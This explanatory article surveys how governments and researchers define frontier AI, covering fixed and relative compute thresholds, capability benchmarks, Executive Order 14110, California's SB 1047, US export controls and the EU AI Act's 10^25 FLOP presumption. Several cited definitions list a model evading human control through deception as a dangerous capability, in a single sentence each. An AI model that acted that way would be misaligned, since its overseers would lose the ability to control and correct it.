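# Defining frontier AI training by compute or performance relative to the state of the art

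## Training compute, performance and the ways to draw a frontier

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that apply only to such models, mainly because a model more capable than any before it may have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet studied. Each rule needs a test for which models or training runs it covers.

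Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on the date. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) listed seven frontier models in May 2026, one from each of seven developers, and noted that the list keeps changing as developers train better ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from frontier models, the subset at or near the state of the art. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing if others overtake it.

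The laws mostly use a fixed threshold (10^25 computing operations in the EU, 10^26 in California and New York), which stays the same until someone amends it. A relative threshold depends on the largest or most capable model existing at a given date, so it changes as the field advances.

### Counting the computation in a training run

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a structure that determines how they combine. Training adjusts the parameters using data. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous and varied body of text, predicting each next token (a word or part of a word), while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more accurate. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

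Developers may then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. This later stage can be long. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep producing gains over many thousands of steps.

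Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. It differs from FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which chip makers use to describe a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. They estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, on rather optimistic assumptions about prices. Because the totals differ so much between models, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

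Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data can estimate its training compute without looking at a single chip. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds* (a study for the European Commission's research service that happens to share its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper), set out the reasoning. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

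training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) uses an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Doubling the training data would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model above it.

Only active parameters count in this formula. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, therefore takes the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference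 of about 6%.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20% to 60% for language models. At 40%, training the 100-billion-parameter model above would take about eight weeks on 10,000 A100s. Across 23 models with both estimates available, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is small compared with an order of magnitude, but it can change the classification of a model just under a threshold.

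Both estimates can be made for a planned training run as well as a finished one, which is a large part of why regulators like training compute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, argues that since regulation may cover development as well as release, a developer should be able to tell before training whether a model will fall under it. At that stage the developer can estimate training compute but can't measure performance, because the model hasn't been trained yet.

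There is less agreement on which computation to count in the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning typically added only around 1% to it. Erben and colleagues would by default include all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and they cite the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose training used roughly 20% of its compute after pretraining. The case for excluding later stages depended heavily on their small size, and it looks weaker now that developers plan for long reinforcement learning.

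### Measuring performance

The basic tool for measuring performance is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. As models improve, a benchmark eventually stops distinguishing between the best ones. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) treats a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.

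A capability index avoids this problem by estimating a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes from the research group Epoch AI, describes a statistical model that places the difficulty of benchmarks and the ability of AI models on one scale, so it can score an AI model from whichever benchmark results are available. Hobbhahn and colleagues use a simpler method, a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Their example combines four benchmarks and gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a score of 0.99.

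Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, which makes it the most predictable of the three measures, but it is a poor guide to how well a model will do on any particular task, and it cannot reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reserves "performance" for technical measures such as loss and uses "capabilities" for success on real tasks. In most comparisons of models "performance" covers both.)

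Index scores are convenient for drawing a legal line, but they are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38, which is almost seven points wide. If a rule covered every model within five points of the best, its margin would be narrower than the uncertainty about this one leading model's score. A more basic problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Nobody can currently say whether five points near the top of the scale is a bigger or smaller gap in ability than five points further down.

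### The general form of a relative threshold

A relative threshold compares a run with a reference model, which can also be a group of models, and allows it to fall behind by some margin. It comes in two forms:

- By compute: a run counts as frontier if its training compute is at least a set fraction of the reference model's.
- By performance: a run counts as frontier if the resulting model scores within a set margin of the best.

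Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe one compute-based definition. A regulator identifies the model with the most training compute at the start of a three-month period. Any model that a developer trains during that period faces extra reporting or transparency requirements if it uses at least one tenth as much compute, a margin of one order of magnitude. They also examine margins of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about one third and one thirtieth as much compute.

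A rule of either form must first settle on a reference model. If the reference is the single largest or best model, one unusual training run moves the line for everyone. Erben and colleagues mention the overall growth trend of frontier training runs as a more stable reference. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes a definition that uses the average capabilities of the most capable existing models. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead have the regulator pick a model on the border of inclusion and use its score as the line, which amounts to choosing a deliberately modest reference and setting the margin at zero.

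A developer knows its own training compute but often has to guess at its rivals', so "the largest run" tends to mean the largest *known* run. Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies could disclose information strategically to shift the line. Performance is easier for outsiders to compare than compute, at least when they have access to the model.

The margin determines how many models are covered besides the leader. In 2024, Heim and Koessler divided models into bands one order of magnitude wide, with those at the frontier using 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who also included the band below would gain a safety margin but cover many models that later prove harmless. Under a performance rule, the margin also corresponds to a period of progress, which gets shorter as progress speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024. A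 five-point deficit that used to equal a year of progress at the top would now equal a little over six months, so the same margin excludes older models sooner. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, which suggests that the speed-up isn't limited to one index.

Regulators also have to decide when to apply the test. They can apply it to a training plan, a finished model or a release, and they can freeze the reference for a while or update it with every new model. Freezing it lets developers know in advance where the line will be, and Kumar and Manning do this for three months at a time. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest updating benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

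Models that aren't publicly released pose a problem under any of these arrangements. Sexton notes that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected companies and organizations because the models were skilled at cyberattack and defense. Counting such models towards the reference raises the line, which may leave the best publicly available models below it. Excluding them means that the measure of the state of the art omits the most advanced models.

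Finally, a rule must specify whether a model can later leave the category. Kumar and Manning apply their test to new models as developers train them and include no step for reassessing old ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some models to drop out as the threshold rises. Letting models leave keeps the category small and current, though an overtaken model has lost none of its abilities.

### Five invented models

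An example with made-up numbers shows how these choices interact. Developers release models A, B and C in year 1. In year 2 they release D and then E. Suppose all five count and each release updates the reference at once. The table compares each model with three lines: a fixed 10^25 FLOP, one tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and 5 points below the best score so far. The last two rows repeat the comparison for A and B after the year 2 releases.

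| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Fixed line | One tenth of the largest run | Within 5 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 100 | In | In (line at 2 × 10^24) | In (line at 95) |
| B, year 1 | 8 × 10^24 | 96 | Out | In | In |
| C, year 1 | 5 × 10^23 | 85 | Out | Out | Out |
| D, year 2 | 10^26 | 115 | In | In (line at 10^25) | In (line at 110) |
| E, year 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 112 | Out | Out | In |
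| A, again in year 2 | 2 × 10^25 | 100 | In | In | Out |
| B, again in year 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 96 | Out | Out | Out |

In year 1, the fixed line covers only A, while both relative lines also cover B, which is close behind A on either measure. D then arrives with five times A's training compute, which raises the relative compute line from 2 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, the same as the fixed line. They match here because of the numbers chosen, but any line set at one tenth of the largest run is below a fixed line of 10^25 FLOP while the largest run is under 10^26 FLOP, and above it once the largest run exceeds that. A relative compute rule therefore covers more models than the fixed one early in the field's growth and fewer later.

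E beats A by 12 points with less than half of A's training compute, so its developer has much better algorithmic efficiency, meaning more performance from a given amount of compute. E qualifies as frontier only under the performance rule. In practice, people would argue about E under either relative rule, because its compute is 10% below the compute line, well within the typical gap between the two ways of estimating compute, and its score is 2 points above the performance line, within the uncertainty of a real index score. If E had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 114, the verdicts would be the same but harder to dispute.

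Whether the compute rule misses E also depends on when the models are judged. If D and E both fall within one of Kumar and Manning's three-month periods, both are compared with A, the threshold is still 2 × 10^24, and E counts as frontier. The same happens if D has not been released and the rule ignores unreleased models.

The rules diverge further when they are applied to A and B again in year 2. B never exceeded the fixed threshold, and it now falls below both relative thresholds. A still qualifies under both compute rules, because 2 × 10^25 FLOP is more than 10^25, but the performance rule drops it because it is now 15 points behind D. By the end of year 2, D is the only model that both relative rules cover. The relative compute rule also covers A, and the performance rule also covers E.

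## 2023 to early 2025: the first definitions and the 10^26 line

The first definitions of frontier AI compared models with existing ones. Most didn't specify how far a model had to exceed existing ones or how to measure its performance, but this mattered little because nobody had to enforce them. By October 2023 the American government had instead adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, which appeared in the main American proposals of the next fifteen months.

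### Comparisons with the best models of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

This threshold is worded as a relative one but works as a fixed one, because it names GPT-4 and so stays at GPT-4's level however far the field advances. The signatories didn't explain how to measure power, but they quoted with approval an OpenAI statement about limiting "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

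On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the model-specific commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The full scope clause, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that these commitments therefore didn't apply to GPT-4 or to any model only as capable as GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023).

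Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body to work on the safety of such models. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines a frontier model as a large, versatile model whose abilities exceed those of "the most advanced existing models". Only organizations that develop and deploy frontier models could join. Taken literally, this test is very hard to keep passing, because each record-breaking model a company releases becomes one of the existing models that its next one has to beat. The test also excludes any company whose models are always a close second.

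The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* later loosened the definition to a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says this is deliberately broader than the current state of the art, so that more organizations can take part. In effect, it sets the margin in time, while other definitions use points or orders of magnitude. A model keeps its status until a better one has been in wide use for a year. Because that period is fixed, faster progress widens the gap in ability between the best and weakest frontier models.

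The UK government needed a definition for the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "match" includes the leading models of the time, which the American commitments and the Forum's first definition had excluded. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples at the time. It excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although the summit also covered some narrow AI with dangerous capabilities.

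At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed further voluntary commitments. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), keeps the British wording almost unchanged, with "today's" removed. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The promises in the Seoul text cover only frontier models, which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. On a strict reading, they therefore don't cover any model from a signatory whose best model trails the leaders. For covered models, each company sets its own thresholds for severe risk and promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below them.

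### Defining the frontier by danger

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, defines frontier models by the harm they could do. They are highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, unprecedented offensive cyber abilities, and evading human control through deception. The definition covers models that only might have such abilities because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. According to the paper, the models in use at the time didn't appear to be dangerous in this sense, but regulators would be prudent to assume that the next generation might be.

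Whether a model counted as frontier AI depended on who was defining the term. Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research organization that wrote recommendations for the Bletchley summit, described frontier models in terms of risks to public safety and concluded that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, qualified. The British government, however, was using ChatGPT's models as its first example of frontier AI at the time.

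By mid-2024, developers had released models stronger than GPT-4, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table applies each definition to three cases at that point: GPT-4, a new model that beats GPT-4 but trails the leader, and a new model that exactly matches the leader.

| Definition | GPT-4 itself | Beats GPT-4, trails the leader | Level with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Out | In | In |
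| White House commitments, July 2023 | Out | In only if "current" means July 2023 | In only if "current" means July 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum, first version | Out | Out | Out |
| UK and Seoul | Out | Out, unless the "most advanced models" are a fairly large group | In |
| Frontier Model Forum, later version | In | In | In |
| Dangerous capabilities | Depends on evidence of danger | Depends on evidence of danger | Depends on evidence of danger |

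A new model that beats every other would satisfy all five comparisons. They give different results for models at or just behind the frontier, where most developers are. Only the Forum's later version still covers GPT-4, and it would have continued to do so until roughly spring 2025, a year after the first clearly stronger models came into wide use.

The main practical weakness of the danger-based definition, which the paper concedes, is that somebody has to assess how likely each model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply. But it is the only one of the six definitions under which GPT-4 could re-enter the category because of something people learn about it. If someone found a reliable way to use GPT-4 for a serious attack, the definitions based on comparisons would still classify it as they did before.

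### A moving frontier or a level of risk

In summer 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and CNAS held a series of workshops on how a regulator should define frontier AI and what it should require of developers. Participants came from academia, civil society and industry, and included both supporters and skeptics of regulation, with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. Toner and Fist, who wrote up their own conclusions afterwards, thought that people were using one term for two categories:

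- models at or beyond the current cutting edge, which "push into the unknown"
- any model above a certain level of risk

The first category moves as the field advances. Toner and Fist distinguished a "thin" frontier, limited to models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes some models behind the leaders. The White House commitments and the Forum's first definition describe a thin frontier, while the Forum's later definition describes a thicker one that reaches back about a year.

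The second category is closer to the reason for regulating, which is the possibility of severe harm. But "frontier" describes it poorly, because over time it would include models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist accepted that governments would probably need to manage risks from both categories and from dangerous narrow models, but judged the moving frontier to be the most feasible basis for frontier regulation.

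Their argument depends on the regulation's main purpose, which was to inform the government. Nobody could say with confidence how models would develop as they advanced or which new abilities would appear, so a government needed information first, and the newest models would provide the most. They suggested a registry in which developers would report the training compute, data, design, test results and security practices of planned or completed models. Licensing, mandatory security practices and compulsory tests for dangerous abilities could come later, when regulators had more staff and the field had agreed on what good tests look like. If the main duty is to inform the government, little is lost when the rule stops covering a model that others have overtaken, because the government already has its report. The argument would be much weaker for a rule that required safeguards, since an overtaken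 model keeps its abilities.

Toner and Fist expected training compute to be useful but insufficient as the test. They worried that new methods might need less of it and that companies might evade a threshold. They compared this to the way many people split large payments into smaller ones because American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Possible additional criteria included benchmark results, the money or energy spent on development, and how widely people use a model. A regulator could start with a very high compute threshold and use these criteria to cover more models, or start with a broad definition and let companies show that they should be exempt.

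*Frontier AI Regulation* reports a similar split among its authors. Some preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at novel and broad capabilities, for example by covering models trained with more compute than any system already in use. That would be a relative compute threshold with a margin of zero.

The choice between the two categories determines whether a compute line should fall or rise over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP could be matched two years later with about 1.6 × 10^25. A line meant to mark a constant level of ability, and so a roughly constant level of risk, would have to fall by the same factor. The article also estimates that the training compute of notable and frontier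 models grows four to five times a year, so a line meant to track the largest runs would have to rise to between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 over the same two years. The two lines would then differ by a factor of at least 100, and a line fixed at 10^26 would be too high to mark the original level of ability and too low to single out the largest runs.

One option in the appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* is to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. The paper estimates that the compute alone for such a run would cost nearly $100 million or more. To account for better algorithms, it suggests that the threshold could be lowered using a formula based on how well new models do on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation.

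Another option in the appendix is to regulate only models that exceed the most capable ones known to be safe. Each new model that turned out to be harmless would raise the threshold, so the rule would cover fewer models as regulators learned more. However, it is difficult to predict whether a planned model will exceed a known-safe one. A model trained with less compute and less data might still be more capable if its developer had a better algorithm, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to determine this.

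### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls its 10^26 line the first living example of a compute threshold. (The EU's 10^25 line followed in 2024.)

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) has both a numerical threshold and a definition in words, which draws the line at a level of risk. The definition covers "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples are close to those in *Frontier AI Regulation*: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and evasion of human control. A model still meets the definition if safeguards stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities.

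The number did the practical work. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for the models and computing clusters that companies would have to report. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

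A cluster that meets the third figure would need about 320,000 A100 chips. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the cluster threshold is roughly the equipment needed to train a reportable model in a month.

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, against about $70 million for 10^26. A university laboratory could afford the smaller run, and the lower threshold does not identify frontier general-purpose AI. It makes sense only as a risk threshold, presumably for models that might help someone design a pathogen.

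A company above a line had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training, how it protected that training from intruders, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the model did in tests designed to find dangerous behavior. This list is much the same as the one in Toner and Fist's registry. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The reporting duty didn't require a company to get a license or approval before training.

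No released model had crossed the 10^26 line when Biden signed the order, so at first the fixed threshold, like a thin frontier, covered only models larger than any in use. It would continue to do so only if someone kept raising it. The order allowed for this by telling the Secretary to define the technical conditions "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". It didn't say whether to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grew or lower it as algorithms became more efficient. The risk-based definition in words would, if anything, favour lowering it.

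### The proposed reporting rule and SB 1047

The Commerce Department first collected the information with a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the department if it was conducting "any AI model training run using more than 10^26" operations or planned to do so in the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer questions from the department. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

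The trigger covered any training run above the line, whatever the model was for. The order's longer description of a dual-use model survived among the definitions, but a company wouldn't have to decide whether its model was dangerous before notifying. The draft also settled a small question of counting that could have halved a company's total. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single combined step, and the department specified that this counts as two operations. (The formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token counts in the same way.)

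The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the 10^26 line was still above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the number of companies to rise as AI advanced, but noted that updates to the technical conditions might hold that number down, which suggests that officials were considering raising the line to keep the group small. The draft left the figure for models at 10^26 and invited comments on it, but didn't propose a formula or timetable for changing it.

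California's legislature considered the same figure in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, the legislature passed it, and the governor vetoed it in September. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model with its own obligations. Fine-tuning with less compute would have produced only a "derivative" of the original model.

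Because the definition required both a minimum amount of compute and a minimum cost, the effective compute threshold would have risen as chips got cheaper, without an amendment to the law. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, a run of that size is too cheap to qualify, and the smallest qualifying run is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computation then halves, the smallest qualifying run grows to about 2.9 × 10^26. The threshold would have followed prices, though, which don't necessarily change at the same rate as the size of the largest training runs.

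President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office in January 2025. That removed the instruction to collect reports and keep the technical conditions up to date, and so removed the main reason for the proposed rule. California still used the 10^26 threshold in a 2025 law, SB 53.

### A threshold tied to the best open model

A week before the change of administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on advanced chips and AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The framework was part of the export regulations and didn't depend on the revoked order.

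The AI Diffusion Framework's controls on models applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private. They did not cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the Commerce Department considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and set the baseline at 10^26 operations. Sending the parameters of a closed model above that line to another country would require a license.

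The baseline came with a comparison. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's guide, explains that the framework exempted any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model, so that the scale could "float upwards". The National Law Review describes a similar test for models that a company builds by training an open-weight model further. Those came under control only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute of the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In symbols, with C standing for the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model:

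line for closed models = the larger of 10^26 and C

line for additional training = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and C/4

Both lines start to rise when C passes 10^26. With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, C would have been about 4 × 10^25, so neither line would have risen. If a developer had then published an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the line for closed models would have tripled to 3 × 10^26 and the line for additional training would have risen to 7.5 × 10^25.

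This is an early example of a relative threshold in a binding American rule, and it has a fixed floor. Unusually, the framework compared a model with the best one that anyone could download, whereas the 2023 definitions used the best in the world. That suits an export control, because there is little point in stopping a company from exporting a model weaker than what foreigners already have. But a developer in any country could have loosened the controls for everyone by publishing a single model.

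The test also mixes performance with compute. "Most advanced" seems to refer to performance, but the test then compares models by number of operations. If the best open model came from an unusually efficient developer, C would be low, and a closed model that was larger but less capable could still need a license. Developers could classify their own models, ask the department for a ruling, or rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. ArentFox Schiff expected some developers to find self-classification difficult.

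The framework took effect on January 13, 2025, but Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) notes that companies had until May 15 to comply. A few days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework, so none of them had to comply.

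## 2024 to 2026: European law and the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It defines its most heavily regulated class of models by comparison with the best existing models, but relies mainly on a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify them. The two tests sometimes give different results, so the Act has separate procedures for models above the threshold that aren't very capable and for capable models below it.

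### A relative definition with a number attached

The Act's duties apply to "providers", the companies or other bodies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, if it produces language or turns text into images or video. Providers of these models must document them and follow copyright rules, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" get no such exemptions and must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

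Whether a model has systemic risk depends on how it compares with other models. Article 3(65) describes systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Like the British government's similar wording of 2023, this leaves open how many models count as the most advanced and how close to them a model must be. Taken literally, "match" means that a model can't fall short at all, but the Commission treats the phrase as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which seems to allow a small gap. The Commission says explicitly that the definition doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability, and it expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

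Article 51 gives a model two ways into the class:

- It has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

In practice, compute serves as a proxy for the benchmarks. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model above this threshold can contest the presumption, and a model below the threshold may still have high-impact capabilities.

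The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51*, it must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It would do so by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The paragraph lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware would be a reason to raise it.

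Annex XIII gives the Commission broad discretion to designate models. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output a model handles, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act, and its reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission could therefore designate a very popular model that is well behind the frontier, which a comparison of capabilities alone would not allow.

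### A large model that trails the best

Suppose a provider plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and expects the model to be about as good as the best models of two years earlier. The planned compute is three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider made the estimate.

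The provider can use the same notice to argue that the model should, "exceptionally", stay out of the class. According to the European Commission, one way is to show that the model doesn't or won't have high-impact capabilities. The evidence would include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data and training methods. The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It takes into account how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so this provider starts at a disadvantage. A two-year gap should still be a strong argument, since the definition moves with the field. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

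Filing the arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much better than the provider forecast. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. A provider can't end the duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and needs continuing attention.

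The provider presents its arguments with its notification, and the Commission compares the model with others at that date. The guidelines describe no similar procedure for a model that was at the frontier when its provider gave notice but later fell two years behind. The relative definition therefore helps decide which models enter the class, but it does much less to remove models that others later overtake.

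### A small model that matches the best

A more efficient developer might train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, that performs as well as the best models available. That model has high-impact capabilities under the definition in Article 3(64). The European Commission interprets the law to mean that a model belongs to the class, and its provider must comply, as soon as the model has those capabilities.

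The provider doesn't have to notify anyone that its model matches the best ones, though. According to a footnote in the guidelines, until the Commission adopts a delegated act, only crossing 10^25 FLOP or modifying an existing high-impact model with enough additional compute can trigger a notification. The Commission also hasn't yet specified which benchmarks or other tools show that a model matches the best ones, so a provider that avoided finding out could probably defend its position for some time.

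The practical remedy is for the Commission to designate the model, which it can do on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider has to comply once the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, a provider with detailed new reasons may ask the Commission to reconsider, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

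All this is likely to happen late. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market. The provider of the large model notifies the Commission before or soon after training starts, and has to prove that the model is unexceptional. But the Commission has to notice the small model, assess it and make the case itself, perhaps when many people are already using it.

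### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, including work done before release to improve a model's abilities. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That is broader than the default Erben and colleagues proposed, which covers only parameter updates. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

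| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computation that updates the model's parameters | Testing that doesn't improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text that another AI model writes), including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
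| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something |

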